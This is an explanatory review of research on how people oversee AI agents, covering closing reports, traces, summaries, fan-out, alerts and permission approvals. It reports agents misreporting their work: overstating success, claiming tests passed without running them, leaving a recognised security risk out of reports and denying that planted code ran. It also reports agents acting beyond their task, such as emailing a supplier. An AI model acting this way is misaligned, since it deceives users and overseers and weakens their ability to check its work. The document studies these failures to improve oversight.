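The formulas account for at least some of that rise. When divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so any sequence the report shares with the plan also appears in the log, and repair can't be positive. Each planned step that the agent skips raises the highest value repair can reach. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich adjusted for the lengths of the plan, log and report, but this doesn't remove the link between the two measures. Pairing each plan and log with a report from a different session could show how large that link's effect is. Until someone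 does this, the drift towards the plan is plausible, but its strength is uncertain. It is still a reason not to treat agreement between the plan and the report as proof that the agent did the work.

### The check that failed

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count claims that the log didn't support. They used simple rules to check claims that named a file or command, and a language model to judge most of the others, which made up just over half of the verdicts.

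To test the model, a human coder judged 99 of these claims without seeing its verdicts. The model marked 66 claims as supported and the coder marked 36. They agreed on 56% of the claims, and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.185. A similar check on how well a model had extracted the agents' plans did pass, with an F1 of 0.81.

For this reason, the study doesn't provide a rate of false claims. The automated process marked 35.3% of claims as unsupported, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from that figure, which they consider a lower bound because the model accepted too many of the agents' claims. The human coder found no support for 63 of the 99 claims, but that isn't a general rate either, because the sample was balanced across the model's verdicts.

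An unsupported claim can still be true, so even a reliable count of unsupported claims wouldn't show how many were false. In one session, an agent reported that all tests passed after it had only searched the test files. The tests might have passed if it had run them.

The model's verdicts also affect the omission figure. A model that links actions to the report too readily lowers the figure, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich argue that true omission could only be higher. However, the limit of one action per claim raises the figure, and the study doesn't show which effect is larger.

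### Should a report mention more?

An omission of 0.91 is not a fault in itself, because a good summary leaves out most of what happened. Nobody at the shop wants a sentence about each of the 24 files the agent read, and a report that mentioned everything would be as long as the log.

What matters is whether the agent kept the consequential actions. Compare two reports it could have written about the refund period:

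- "I edited the returns page, updated an email template, changed the refund check and ran the tests."
- "I changed the refund limit at the payment provider, emailed a supplier, updated the help page and removed the sentence about faulty goods."

Each report mentions 4 of the 44 actions, so both omit 40. But only the second would prompt the website owner to talk to her three colleagues.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study doesn't distinguish between these reports, because it counts reading a file the same as emailing a supplier. They identified 1,148 tool calls that looked irreversible, such as deleting whole folders, but their omission figures don't separate out those calls. Checking how many of those calls appeared in the reports would come much closer to answering what the shop's owners want to know.

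*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) offers more direct evidence from a security experiment. *Module shadowing* means giving a file the same name as a software library, so that a program loads the file instead. Agents triggered planted code this way in 62 trials. They expressed awareness of the risk during the session in 46 of those trials but mentioned the security issue in only 13 final reports, so in at least 33 trials an agent recognised the risk and left it out of its report. Some of the reports that did mention the issue falsely denied that the planted code had run. The experiment staged only one kind of incident, so it doesn't show how often agents leave out something routine, such as an email.

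### How often agents misreport their work

Yang and colleagues manually checked claims in 435 reports sampled from SWE-chat. One of them compared each report with the session's records, and another verified the result. They found that 162 reports (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't justify, and 57 contained three or more. They caution against treating these figures as estimates for the whole collection, partly because they couldn't settle some claims.

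They also studied 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them.

| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" but had sent the changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | The agent claimed that a tool printed no completion message in a trial run, but it did |
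| Evidence from the wrong place | 8.3% | The agent called a new version "healthy" on the basis of a check on the old one |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims had several problems. Much of the work behind these claims was real. The agent that reported "Done" had passed 225 tests, so a colleague who checked only the test results would have found nothing wrong.

Admissions of failure may be more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests how well coding agents can build other agents, the record contradicted nine reports, all of them claims of completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted that it had failed or only partly finished. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer with little time should start with claims of completion.

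*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. Agents had misreported the status of their work in 22.58% of these episodes. In one, a developer asked an agent to confirm that a task was complete and working, and the agent answered that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error because the database had no column for it.

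The share of episodes involving inaccurate reports grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but the number of episodes per developer message fell, so agents didn't necessarily misreport their work more often. Some of the growth may come from a shift towards command-line agents, whose episodes more often involved inaccurate reports. When Tang and colleagues examined code editors and command-line tools separately, the growth wasn't statistically significant in either.

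The 22.58% also isn't a rate of inaccurate reports, because it covers only problems that a developer noticed and raised in the conversation. The shop's other three owners would never appear in the data, since they weren't in the conversation. These studies don't independently confirm one another, because Tang and colleagues' data include 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues found their 339 claims by starting from Tang and colleagues' episodes.

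### Pull-request descriptions

Colleagues who never see an agent's closing report may still read its pull request description. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared 23,247 such descriptions with the code. They scored each on whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of files it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task.

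By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) had a serious mismatch, with rates from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. However, the score found only 55% of the mismatches in a hand-labelled sample. Gong and colleagues then classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. In 45.4%, the agent claimed changes that weren't in the code, and in 22.0% it understated how much it had changed.

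Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch and 80.0% of the others. The mismatched descriptions may not be the reason for the gap, because 18.8% of them were placeholders or incomplete, and maintainers would probably reject unfinished work however the agent described it.

The 1.7% is so far below Yang and colleagues' 37% largely because the methods measure different things. A score based on length and file types can't detect when an agent falsely claims to have tested something. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) has the same limitation. It found that agents' descriptions were generally close in meaning to their diffs, but such a description can still leave out an important deletion.

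*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents were better than people at describing individual commits (saved sets of changes) but worse at summarising a whole pull request. A colleague catching up in the morning mostly needs the pull request summary.

### Linking each claim to the log

One remedy is to let readers open the evidence behind each claim. An ordinary log isn't enough because, as the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out, it can show that an agent called a tool without showing which result supported a later statement.

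*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that turns a session's records into a map of claims, actions, files and checks. In one example, an agent added a function to a Python library and tested it, then found and fixed a problem with missing data and ran another test. The agent reported one passing test run in its final status, but the map shows which test covered which behaviour. The system copies the records from the session, but a model infers the links between them and can make mistakes. The paper gives two examples and does not test whether reviewers find more errors with the map.

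The agent can also record the links as it writes its answer, as in *TRACER* (2026), but it may cite one tool result while relying on another.

*Actions with Receipts* (2026) links each claim to an exact passage in the log with a receipt, which contains a quotation, its position and a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the text). Readers can verify that the passage is genuine, but they still have to judge whether it supports the claim. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported "All clean" after a code checker printed "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." A receipt for that line would be valid, but the line shows only that the checker ran. A later check found a formatting error.

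Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking an agent's claims about actions and its claims about outcomes to different evidence. "I changed the refund limit" should link to the tool call that changed it, while "refunds now stop after 14 days" should link to a check that confirmed it. An interface could flag any outcome that no check supports. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes something similar for research, where a reviewer could go straight to the claims that the evidence contradicts or doesn't support.

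Software can also check the claims in an agent's report. Yang and colleagues' detector found 87% of the claims they had labeled unfaithful, and 91% of its warnings were correct by the same labels. But they warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out.

These links don't help with an action that the agent never mentions. If the report leaves out the supplier, for example, there is no sentence to click on. To catch omissions, the software would have to go through the log and check that the report covers each consequential action. For the shop, it would check the three actions outside the repository, and it could add any missing ones to the end of the report.

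## Does showing more detail help people find an agent's errors?

The website owner could read the trace instead of relying on the closing report. The trace consists of the agent's plans, actions, commentary and screenshots, as shown in the interface. It contains much of what the report omits, but reading all of it takes more attention than people usually give it. A summary takes less attention but can hide the step that went wrong.

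### How long a ten-minute run takes to read

Coding agents write several times faster than people read. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measured output speed in about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers and found a median of 46.8 tokens a second for Claude Code and 33.9 for Codex. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) converts this to about 5.3 tokens a second, counting a token as three quarters of a word.

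If an agent wrote for ten minutes without a break, reading its output would take over an hour:

| Agent | Tokens in 600 seconds | Reading time at 5.3 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 28,080 | 88 minutes |
| Codex | 20,340 | 64 minutes |

However, agents spend much of their time waiting for tools. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the model was generating output for only 41% of the time agents took to respond to requests. Counting only that share, the reading times fall to about 36 and 26 minutes. Some of the output is also reasoning that the logs store only in encrypted form. Such reasoning made up about 41% of Codex's output, which leaves roughly a quarter of an hour of readable text.

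These estimates leave out what the tools returned, such as the contents of files. In the median step, the model wrote 214 tokens and received 875 new ones, so a trace that included everything would take far longer to read. People also read code and logs more slowly than prose. Someone could realistically read the whole trace after an important run, but not after every run.

In practice, people may stop much sooner. Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four software engineers use a coding agent to write a script that copied data between Excel files. All four concentrated while planning the task. Once the agent started working, two looked around the room, and another said of its results, "I'm not reading all of that." Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script had, and only two understood what the first function did. An engineer can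 judge a script without counting its functions, and a study of four people can't show how common this behaviour is. But Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which 17 developers similarly described spot-checking agents' work instead of reviewing it in full.

Some interfaces now show less by default. In Claude Code, summaries of the model's reasoning are off by default in interactive sessions, according to Anthropic's documentation. A member of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, explained that "most people don't look at it". When the interface also stopped listing the files the agent read, one user objected in a thread with bcherny that the list had helped them decide when to interrupt and add information.

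### What people missed in a full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, works in a web browser. Its trace contains the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

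In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent along the way.

| Task | Failed attempts | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online order | 1 of 9 | The trace listed three items in the cart, but there were only two |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to the recipes |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent couldn't find a child's ticket price, so it estimated one |

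These were failures of the person and the agent together, so they don't show how many errors people overlooked. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent estimated the child's price. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

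Participants described the trace as repetitive and tiring to read, and one said it was hard to go back after missing something. But nobody did these tasks with a shorter trace, so the study can't show that the length caused the failures.

### Three ways to shorten the trace

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for the answer, ticked off the ones the agent had met, and stated the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants, eight of whom had been in the first study, had to decide whether the agent's finished answers were correct. They could also open the full trace.

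| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

The percentages for the flowchart and the specification come from small counts, 9 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each kind of summary was also tested on different tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. People spent the most time with the specification and turned to the full trace eight times while using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation summary. The specification may therefore have helped partly because it led people to check the full trace.

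### Why a reasonable process misleads people

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

This is weak evidence because a successful run and a failed one can have the same flowchart. For the aquarium task, the flowchart might show the agent opening the website, finding the ticket prices, adding them up and comparing the total with the cost of passes. Those steps would look just as sensible if the agent had guessed one of the prices.

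An overview of the process is more useful for spotting a missing step. One participant followed the flow of the agent's decisions, noticed that it hadn't checked whether the author of a review had a child, and correctly rejected its answer. An overview can still hide a mistake inside one of the steps.

Evidence can reassure people in the same way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the summary showed evidence for every criterion they could think of. Others believed they had checked thoroughly but hadn't opened all the screenshots. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a review of research on oversight, reports that people also take fluent writing and citations as signs of accuracy, and that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

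### Faster and more confident, but hardly more accurate

The interface in the third study combined the specification with the full trace. Selecting a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant it hadn't found enough information, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted the requirement.

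Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

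Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, which makes it possible to compare effects measured in seconds with effects measured on a rating scale:

g = J × (new average − old average) ÷ pooled standard deviation

J corrects for small samples by slightly reducing the result. People rejected wrong answers about 41 seconds faster with the new interface, and the pooled standard deviation was about 62 seconds, which gives −0.67. Multiplying by a J of 0.97 gives −0.65. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues count 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

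With so few participants, the intervals are wide. The new interface might have made error-finding much faster or slightly slower. It might also have improved accuracy considerably or reduced it, so the study doesn't rule out an effect on accuracy. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and this was one of several subgroups. The calculation also treats the answers in each subgroup as independent, although the same person could have given two of them.

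The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers whether they used the ordinary trace or the new interface. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface only because people wrongly rejected none of the right answers, compared with two with the ordinary trace. With the new interface, they were also more confident about the 11 wrong answers they missed.

The study's design may have hidden a real benefit. Participants could use a web browser, and many did the tasks themselves, which would have helped them equally with both interfaces. The interface also based its ticks on the agent's account, so it showed a green tick even when the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that such ticks could have raised people's confidence, but they didn't test this.

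*AgentGUI* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from a better display. Eight people answered questions about agents' runs, such as how an agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. They answered 93% correctly with the new interface and 80% with an existing dashboard. However, these questions told people what to look up, while someone checking an agent's work first has to figure out what might be wrong.

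### What each remedy leaves out

Participants in the design study wanted a summary that they could open up for details. *Atlas* (2026) provides this for research agents, whose runs in its user study lasted 84 minutes on average. Each step has a short card, and branches show the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. The branches partly meet a request from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants, who wanted to see the paths an agent hadn't taken.

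However, people open a detail only if something prompts them to. Long and colleagues gave 16 developers an overview of several coding agents at work. Nine said it made no difference to how easily they could verify the agents' output, four preferred the overview for this and three preferred working without it. One noticed "a tendency to just keep going forward" instead of inspecting the work. Without the overview, others had kept the details in mind by piecing together each agent's progress themselves, which the overview made unnecessary. The study didn't measure how accurately the developers verified the output. Long and colleagues recommend making the code behind each summary easy to reach, and showing more detail for a change to a database's structure than for a typo fix.

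A display can start with whatever is most surprising, as Taxi's scheduled reports do. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether monitoring programs can find consequential choices that an agent didn't bring to the user's attention and point to the evidence for each. When a display highlights some items, readers may assume that everything else has been checked, which makes them less likely to find an error the monitor missed. If a monitor raises many false alarms, people stop reading its warnings.

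A report can list the assumptions an agent made, such as "I applied the new refund period to orders that customers had already placed." The person who keeps the accounts could then object immediately, even if the agent might not have thought the point important enough to interrupt anyone. Participants in the second and third studies praised these lists, and two used them to find errors. But long lists take time to read, and two people worried that a short one was incomplete. A list can also include only the assumptions that the agent or a monitor has identified.

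Links from each claim to its evidence save people from searching the trace, and in the second study people judged wrong answers fastest with the citation summary. However, three participants found the summary disorienting because it didn't follow the order of events. One explained that an early error makes everything after it unreliable, which is hard to see when the citations are out of order. Another complained that citations forced them to think along the same path as the agent. Links also can't lead to a source the agent never opened, such as a supplier's terms.

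Combining these remedies may not be enough. The interface in the third study offered an overview, stated assumptions and linked to evidence, but people still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

### Can people test the result and ignore the process?

If full traces take too long to read and summaries make people overconfident, people could instead test the result. A good test doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work, and people who don't read that account can't be misled by how reasonable the process looks. In the second study, people judged wrong answers best with the specification, which focused most on the result, and this offers some support for testing. The engineers in Catalan and colleagues' study also paid more attention to the output than to the code. This worked for one of them, who noticed inconsistencies and gave the agent clearer instructions until the result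 was right.

Tests catch only the errors that someone thought to test for. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing a coding agent ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the missed defects to people running generic checks instead of gathering evidence that could diagnose a particular problem.

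At the shop, the website's tests could all pass even if the returns page doesn't mention faulty goods. It would be more useful to check a specific worry. For example, the person who keeps the accounts could create a test order dated 20 days ago, before the change, and see whether the customer can still get a refund.

Some results can't be checked without knowing how the agent reached them. The saving on aquarium passes is a single number that looks the same whether the child's ticket price came from the website or from a guess. To verify the number, someone has to see its source or do the task again. Testing the result also misses harm the agent caused along the way. The returns page could be perfect even if the agent had sent a supplier an unwanted email.

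Tests are a sensible first check wherever someone can say what the correct result is. Reviewers can then spend the time saved checking the agent's assumptions, its sources and anything it did outside the workspace. No study has compared this division of effort with reading the trace or relying on tests alone.

Relying on tests is also a problem because people often don't know exactly what they want until they see the work. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, some participants added menu items after seeing what the restaurant offered, and others asked for a different format once they had the output. One participant received five of the six tuna recipes and decided this was "probably good enough".

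*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls such changes criteria drift. Its participants needed criteria to grade a language model's outputs, but they also had to grade some outputs before they could state their criteria. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one said. Participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, though the study's software required them to start a new round to do so. They also reinterpreted existing criteria as they graded.

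The website owner could have the same experience. Before the session, she might have written a test that every page gives the refund period as 14 days. She might not realise until she read the new returns page that customers who had already ordered should keep the old terms. Her test would have passed anyway, because it didn't cover those customers.

A change in criteria isn't always an improvement, though. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found a similar pattern and raises the question of how much people were revising their criteria and how much they were just reacting to the outputs they saw. Someone who accepts five recipes out of six may have realised that five are enough, or may have lowered the standard to match what the agent delivered. If the website owner writes down her criteria before looking at the result and records any later changes, her colleagues can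 at least see which standards she changed and ask her why.

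## How can one person keep up with several agents at once?

Checking an agent's assumptions and sources takes time, and someone who runs five agents has to do it for each one. Suppose the website owner has one agent rewriting product descriptions, another repairing the search page and a third updating the email templates. While she reviews one agent's work, another may be waiting for an answer. How many agents she can run depends on how long each can work without her and how much of her time it takes when it does need her.

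### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of agents one person can keep usefully at work at once. The measure comes from research on supervising robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits it to Olsen and Goodrich, who proposed it in 2003, and takes its definitions from a 2005 paper by Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues. Neglect time is how long an operator can expect to ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with the robot.

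Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose each of the owner's agents works for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of her time to answer a question. While one agent works, she can help 12/3 = 4 others, so her fan-out is 5. These five interactions fill the whole 15-minute cycle, leaving no time for her own work.

Suppose she also reviews what each agent has done, which takes another 6 minutes per cycle. Interaction time rises to 9 minutes, and fan-out falls to 12/9 + 1, or about 2.3. She could run two agents comfortably, but a third would regularly have to wait.

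Letting agents work longer on their own raises fan-out only to a limited extent, because they also produce more to review. If the agents worked for 24 minutes and the review took 12, fan-out would rise only to 24/15 + 1 = 2.6. If she needs half a minute to review each minute of work, fan-out will stay below 3 however long the agents run.

*Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023) distinguishes direct interaction time from indirect interaction time, a rough equivalent of review time that depends partly on how much the operator trusts the robot. An owner who trusts her agent less will similarly spend longer checking it.

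Measured fan-out for robots varies widely. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood found that the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight in a simulated search, but expected this number to depend heavily on the task. In a search-and-rescue experiment, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. By the formula, the first robot took up about 43% of the operator's time and the second about 60%.

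### When several agents need her at once

The formula uses averages, so it doesn't show what happens when several agents need attention at the same moment. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from tests with one robot that ten would take up 8.5% to 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task. It warns that these averages don't limit how many alerts could arrive at once or how long the waits could be.

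If all five of the owner's agents stop with a question at the same time, the first gets an answer straight away, but the last waits 12 minutes, and the five wait a total of 30 minutes. If every cycle took exactly 15 minutes, they would all stop together only once, because answering them in turn would space them out. But some questions take longer than others. In a standard queueing model with the same averages and exponentially distributed times, each agent waits nearly four minutes per cycle, even though the owner is idle a fifth of the time.

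Interaction time can also grow with the number of agents, because the owner has to remember what each one was doing. *FleetScape* (2026), which used fan-out to choose the size of drone fleets, allowed about 33 seconds for taking manual control of a drone and 5 more for the pilot to regain situational awareness. Someone returning to a coding session may need much longer. Long and colleagues interviewed a developer who couldn't remember what they had told an agent by the time they returned to its window.

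The formula also treats robots as independent, but agents may change the same files. Another developer found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one at a time would have.

Neglect time is the hardest quantity to know for an agent. An agent that has stopped to ask a question has clearly reached the end of its neglect time. But an agent that has misunderstood its task may keep working, and it looks the same as one that is doing well on a display of which agents are busy.

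### When an alert should interrupt

Since the owner can't attend to every agent at once, the software has to choose which alerts to show immediately. A simple rule is to alert her now if the expected loss from waiting is greater than the cost of the interruption:

Probability of a problem × extra loss if she learns of it later > cost of interrupting her

The table applies this to two actions, with invented figures. Later means at her next break, in an hour.

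| | New wording on an unpublished page | Email to a supplier about new terms |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a problem | 10% | 5% |
| Extra loss if she learns of it later | 5 minutes of her time | 240 minutes of her time |
| Expected loss from waiting | 0.5 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Cost of interrupting her | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Decision | Wait | Alert now |

The email is less likely to contain a mistake, but it justifies an interruption because nobody can take it back. The alert has to reach her before the agent sends the email, so that she can still prevent the loss.

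The agent could also save the email as a draft and carry on with other work. If she took an hour to respond, the email would only go out an hour later, so the alert could wait for her break. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer reversible steps such as drafts and trial runs. It also recommends deciding in advance how to supervise each kind of action. Low-risk browsing may need only a log and a check afterwards, while high-impact actions generally need a preview or explicit approval.

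Someone still has to estimate the figures, which can be very different for the same edit depending on where it is made. If the new wording were on the published returns page, the owner could reverse it just as easily, but the loss would grow with every customer who relied on it.

The rule also considers only one action at a time, but an agent's mistake can spoil the steps that follow it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) point out this limitation in Horvitz's earlier expected-utility models. Suppose an agent goes wrong at step 4 of 20. If the owner checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 17 steps. If she checks after every fifth step, it has to redo only two, but she has to check four times even when the agent makes no mistakes.

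Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people supervise agents, and seven of them disliked checking the work only at the end. People usually checked whether the result was right, looked for the error, corrected it, and had the agent redo the work from there. Zhou and colleagues then built a model that uses the time these steps take to choose the check points that should let the whole task finish soonest.

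In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.54% less time with the model's checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 of them preferred the model's checks. The participants were there to monitor agents and fix their mistakes, so they were available whenever a check came. Someone supervising four other agents might leave a check unanswered, and the agent would lose time waiting.

### Batching alerts and sorting them by state

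Batching means holding alerts that can wait and delivering them together. The owner might get one message at eleven o'clock with six small questions about product descriptions, and answer them all while she has the descriptions in mind. Software can also wait for a natural break, such as when she sends a message or closes a task. It needs a maximum delay, because someone absorbed in a difficult job may not take a break for two hours.

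Sorting by state makes it easier to decide what to look at first. Four states cover most of what a supervisor needs to know:

| State | What it means | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| Working | The agent is carrying out its task | Nothing, unless it is taking unusually long |
| Waiting for input | The agent can't continue without an answer | Answers first, since the agent is idle |
| Finished | The agent reports that it is done | Reviews the work at her next break |
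| Accepted | A person has reviewed the work and approved it | Nothing |

Without the last state, unchecked work looks the same as approved work. The display also shouldn't mark an agent as working just because its last message was recent. If a command that normally takes two minutes has been running for ten, the owner may need to look.

Open-source projects had trouble with badly timed alerts before they had agents. Many used bots, simpler programs that ran tests, updated dependencies or welcomed newcomers. In *Don't Disturb Me*, Wessel, Wiese and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 people who worked with such bots or built them. Noise was the most common complaint. Eight people mentioned how often or when bots acted, five complained of long messages, and four complained of unwanted actions.

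Timing could make even a harmless message annoying. One maintainer said that if a bot's welcome message appeared within a second or two, he saw it while the page was still open. If it appeared three minutes later, he got a notification, assumed that a person had a question, and returned to the page only to find the bot's message. Another bot, which closed inactive discussions, posted all its missed comments at once when it recovered from a failure.

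Interviewees also said they missed important comments from people among the bots' messages. Eight said having several bots made the noise worse, and one described a project with 30 bots, each commenting on its own schedule. Applying the interruption rule to each agent separately doesn't account for this combined load. Ten agents could each send an alert that seems worth six minutes, and together the alerts could take up an hour. Software that manages alerts for all the agents could set a total daily limit and rank the alerts against one another.

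Some maintainers responded by making bots act less often or turning off their comments, and others stopped watching a project. Someone who does the same with agents will also miss important alerts. Wessel and colleagues' interviews show what annoyed people, but not how much time they lost to it.

### What a dashboard changed for 16 developers

Long and colleagues studied people who run several coding agents at once. They first interviewed 14 experienced developers and researchers at their own organisation in June 2026. Eight usually ran three sessions at a time, and most ran between two and four. One handed small, separate problems to 20 sessions in the cloud.

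The interviewees had improvised ways of keeping track. Ten arranged their windows so they could see every session at a glance, and eleven divided the work so agents wouldn't touch the same parts. They still missed things, most often errors and requests for clarification, which needed the quickest response. One interviewee would return to a session and find it stuck.

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool with three parts. A planning view identifies tasks that depend on each other or change the same file, and suggests an order. A logger records and briefly summarizes each session. A dashboard shows a card for each task. When an agent needs an answer, the task's card turns yellow, blinks and displays the question. When an agent reports that it has finished, the card turns green, but the task counts as done only after the developer confirms it.

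Sixteen developers worked on two small projects in August 2026, spending 20 minutes on each. They used ParallelPilot for one project and their choice of ordinary windows and notes for the other. Each project had six tickets, or small programming tasks. Half the developers used ParallelPilot first.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
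| Developers who completed all six tickets | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Most agents running at once, on average | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Perceived control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Perceived success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The last two differences weren't statistically significant. With only 16 people, the study can't rule out a modest improvement in either, but any improvement would be much smaller than the one in noticing when an agent needed attention.

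The 63% rise in tickets per minute came from tasks that didn't require anyone to review or merge the code. In terms of fan-out, the study measured a time closer to the 3 minutes of interaction than to the 9 minutes that include review. A ticket took about 3.7 minutes without ParallelPilot and about 2.2 with it. If each ticket had also needed 3 minutes of review that the tool didn't shorten and the developer couldn't overlap with other work, the rise would have been about 27%.

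ParallelPilot also used a language model to plan the work, so some of the gain may come from better division of tasks rather than from the dashboard. Most participants were fairly new to running agents in parallel, and experienced developers with their own methods might gain less.

### Why noticing a problem isn't enough

Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) divides effective oversight of agents into four components. A Social Science Research Council page about their fieldwork in a biology laboratory lists these as knowing what the system can and can't do, observing its actions, controlling its behaviour, and intervening in time when it fails. ParallelPilot mainly helped with observation and timing. A yellow card shows the owner that an agent has a question about the search page, but she needs to know how the search works to answer it well.

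The dashboard may even have reduced that knowledge, because developers no longer had to piece together each agent's progress. One developer described "giving up my internal representation". Another compared the change to an engineer becoming a manager, who follows goals and progress but knows fewer details when something goes wrong.

Managers can supervise large teams successfully without knowing every detail, partly because they know their staff and can hold them accountable. Long and colleagues question how far these features carry over to agents. The measures were ratings, so a developer who felt no more in control may still have redirected agents better. A study could test this by putting the same mistakes into agents' work with and without the dashboard and counting how many people corrected them.

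### How carefully people approve requests

Many agents stop and ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. These requests also interrupt people and shorten neglect time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention.

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate doesn't measure how many requests they read, because most are probably for safe, routine commands that a careful reader would also approve.

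The same announcement describes a more informative experiment, in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

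The testers had nothing at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own code. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default for many users, so an independent replication would be valuable. Still, the artificial setting alone does not easily explain the fall over the course of a session, which is what one would expect if people were getting used to pressing "approve".

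In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1% of the software practitioners surveyed said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky. But they can do this only if they recognise which requests are risky. In a preliminary study with 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* found that people were often unaware of their lapses in oversight.

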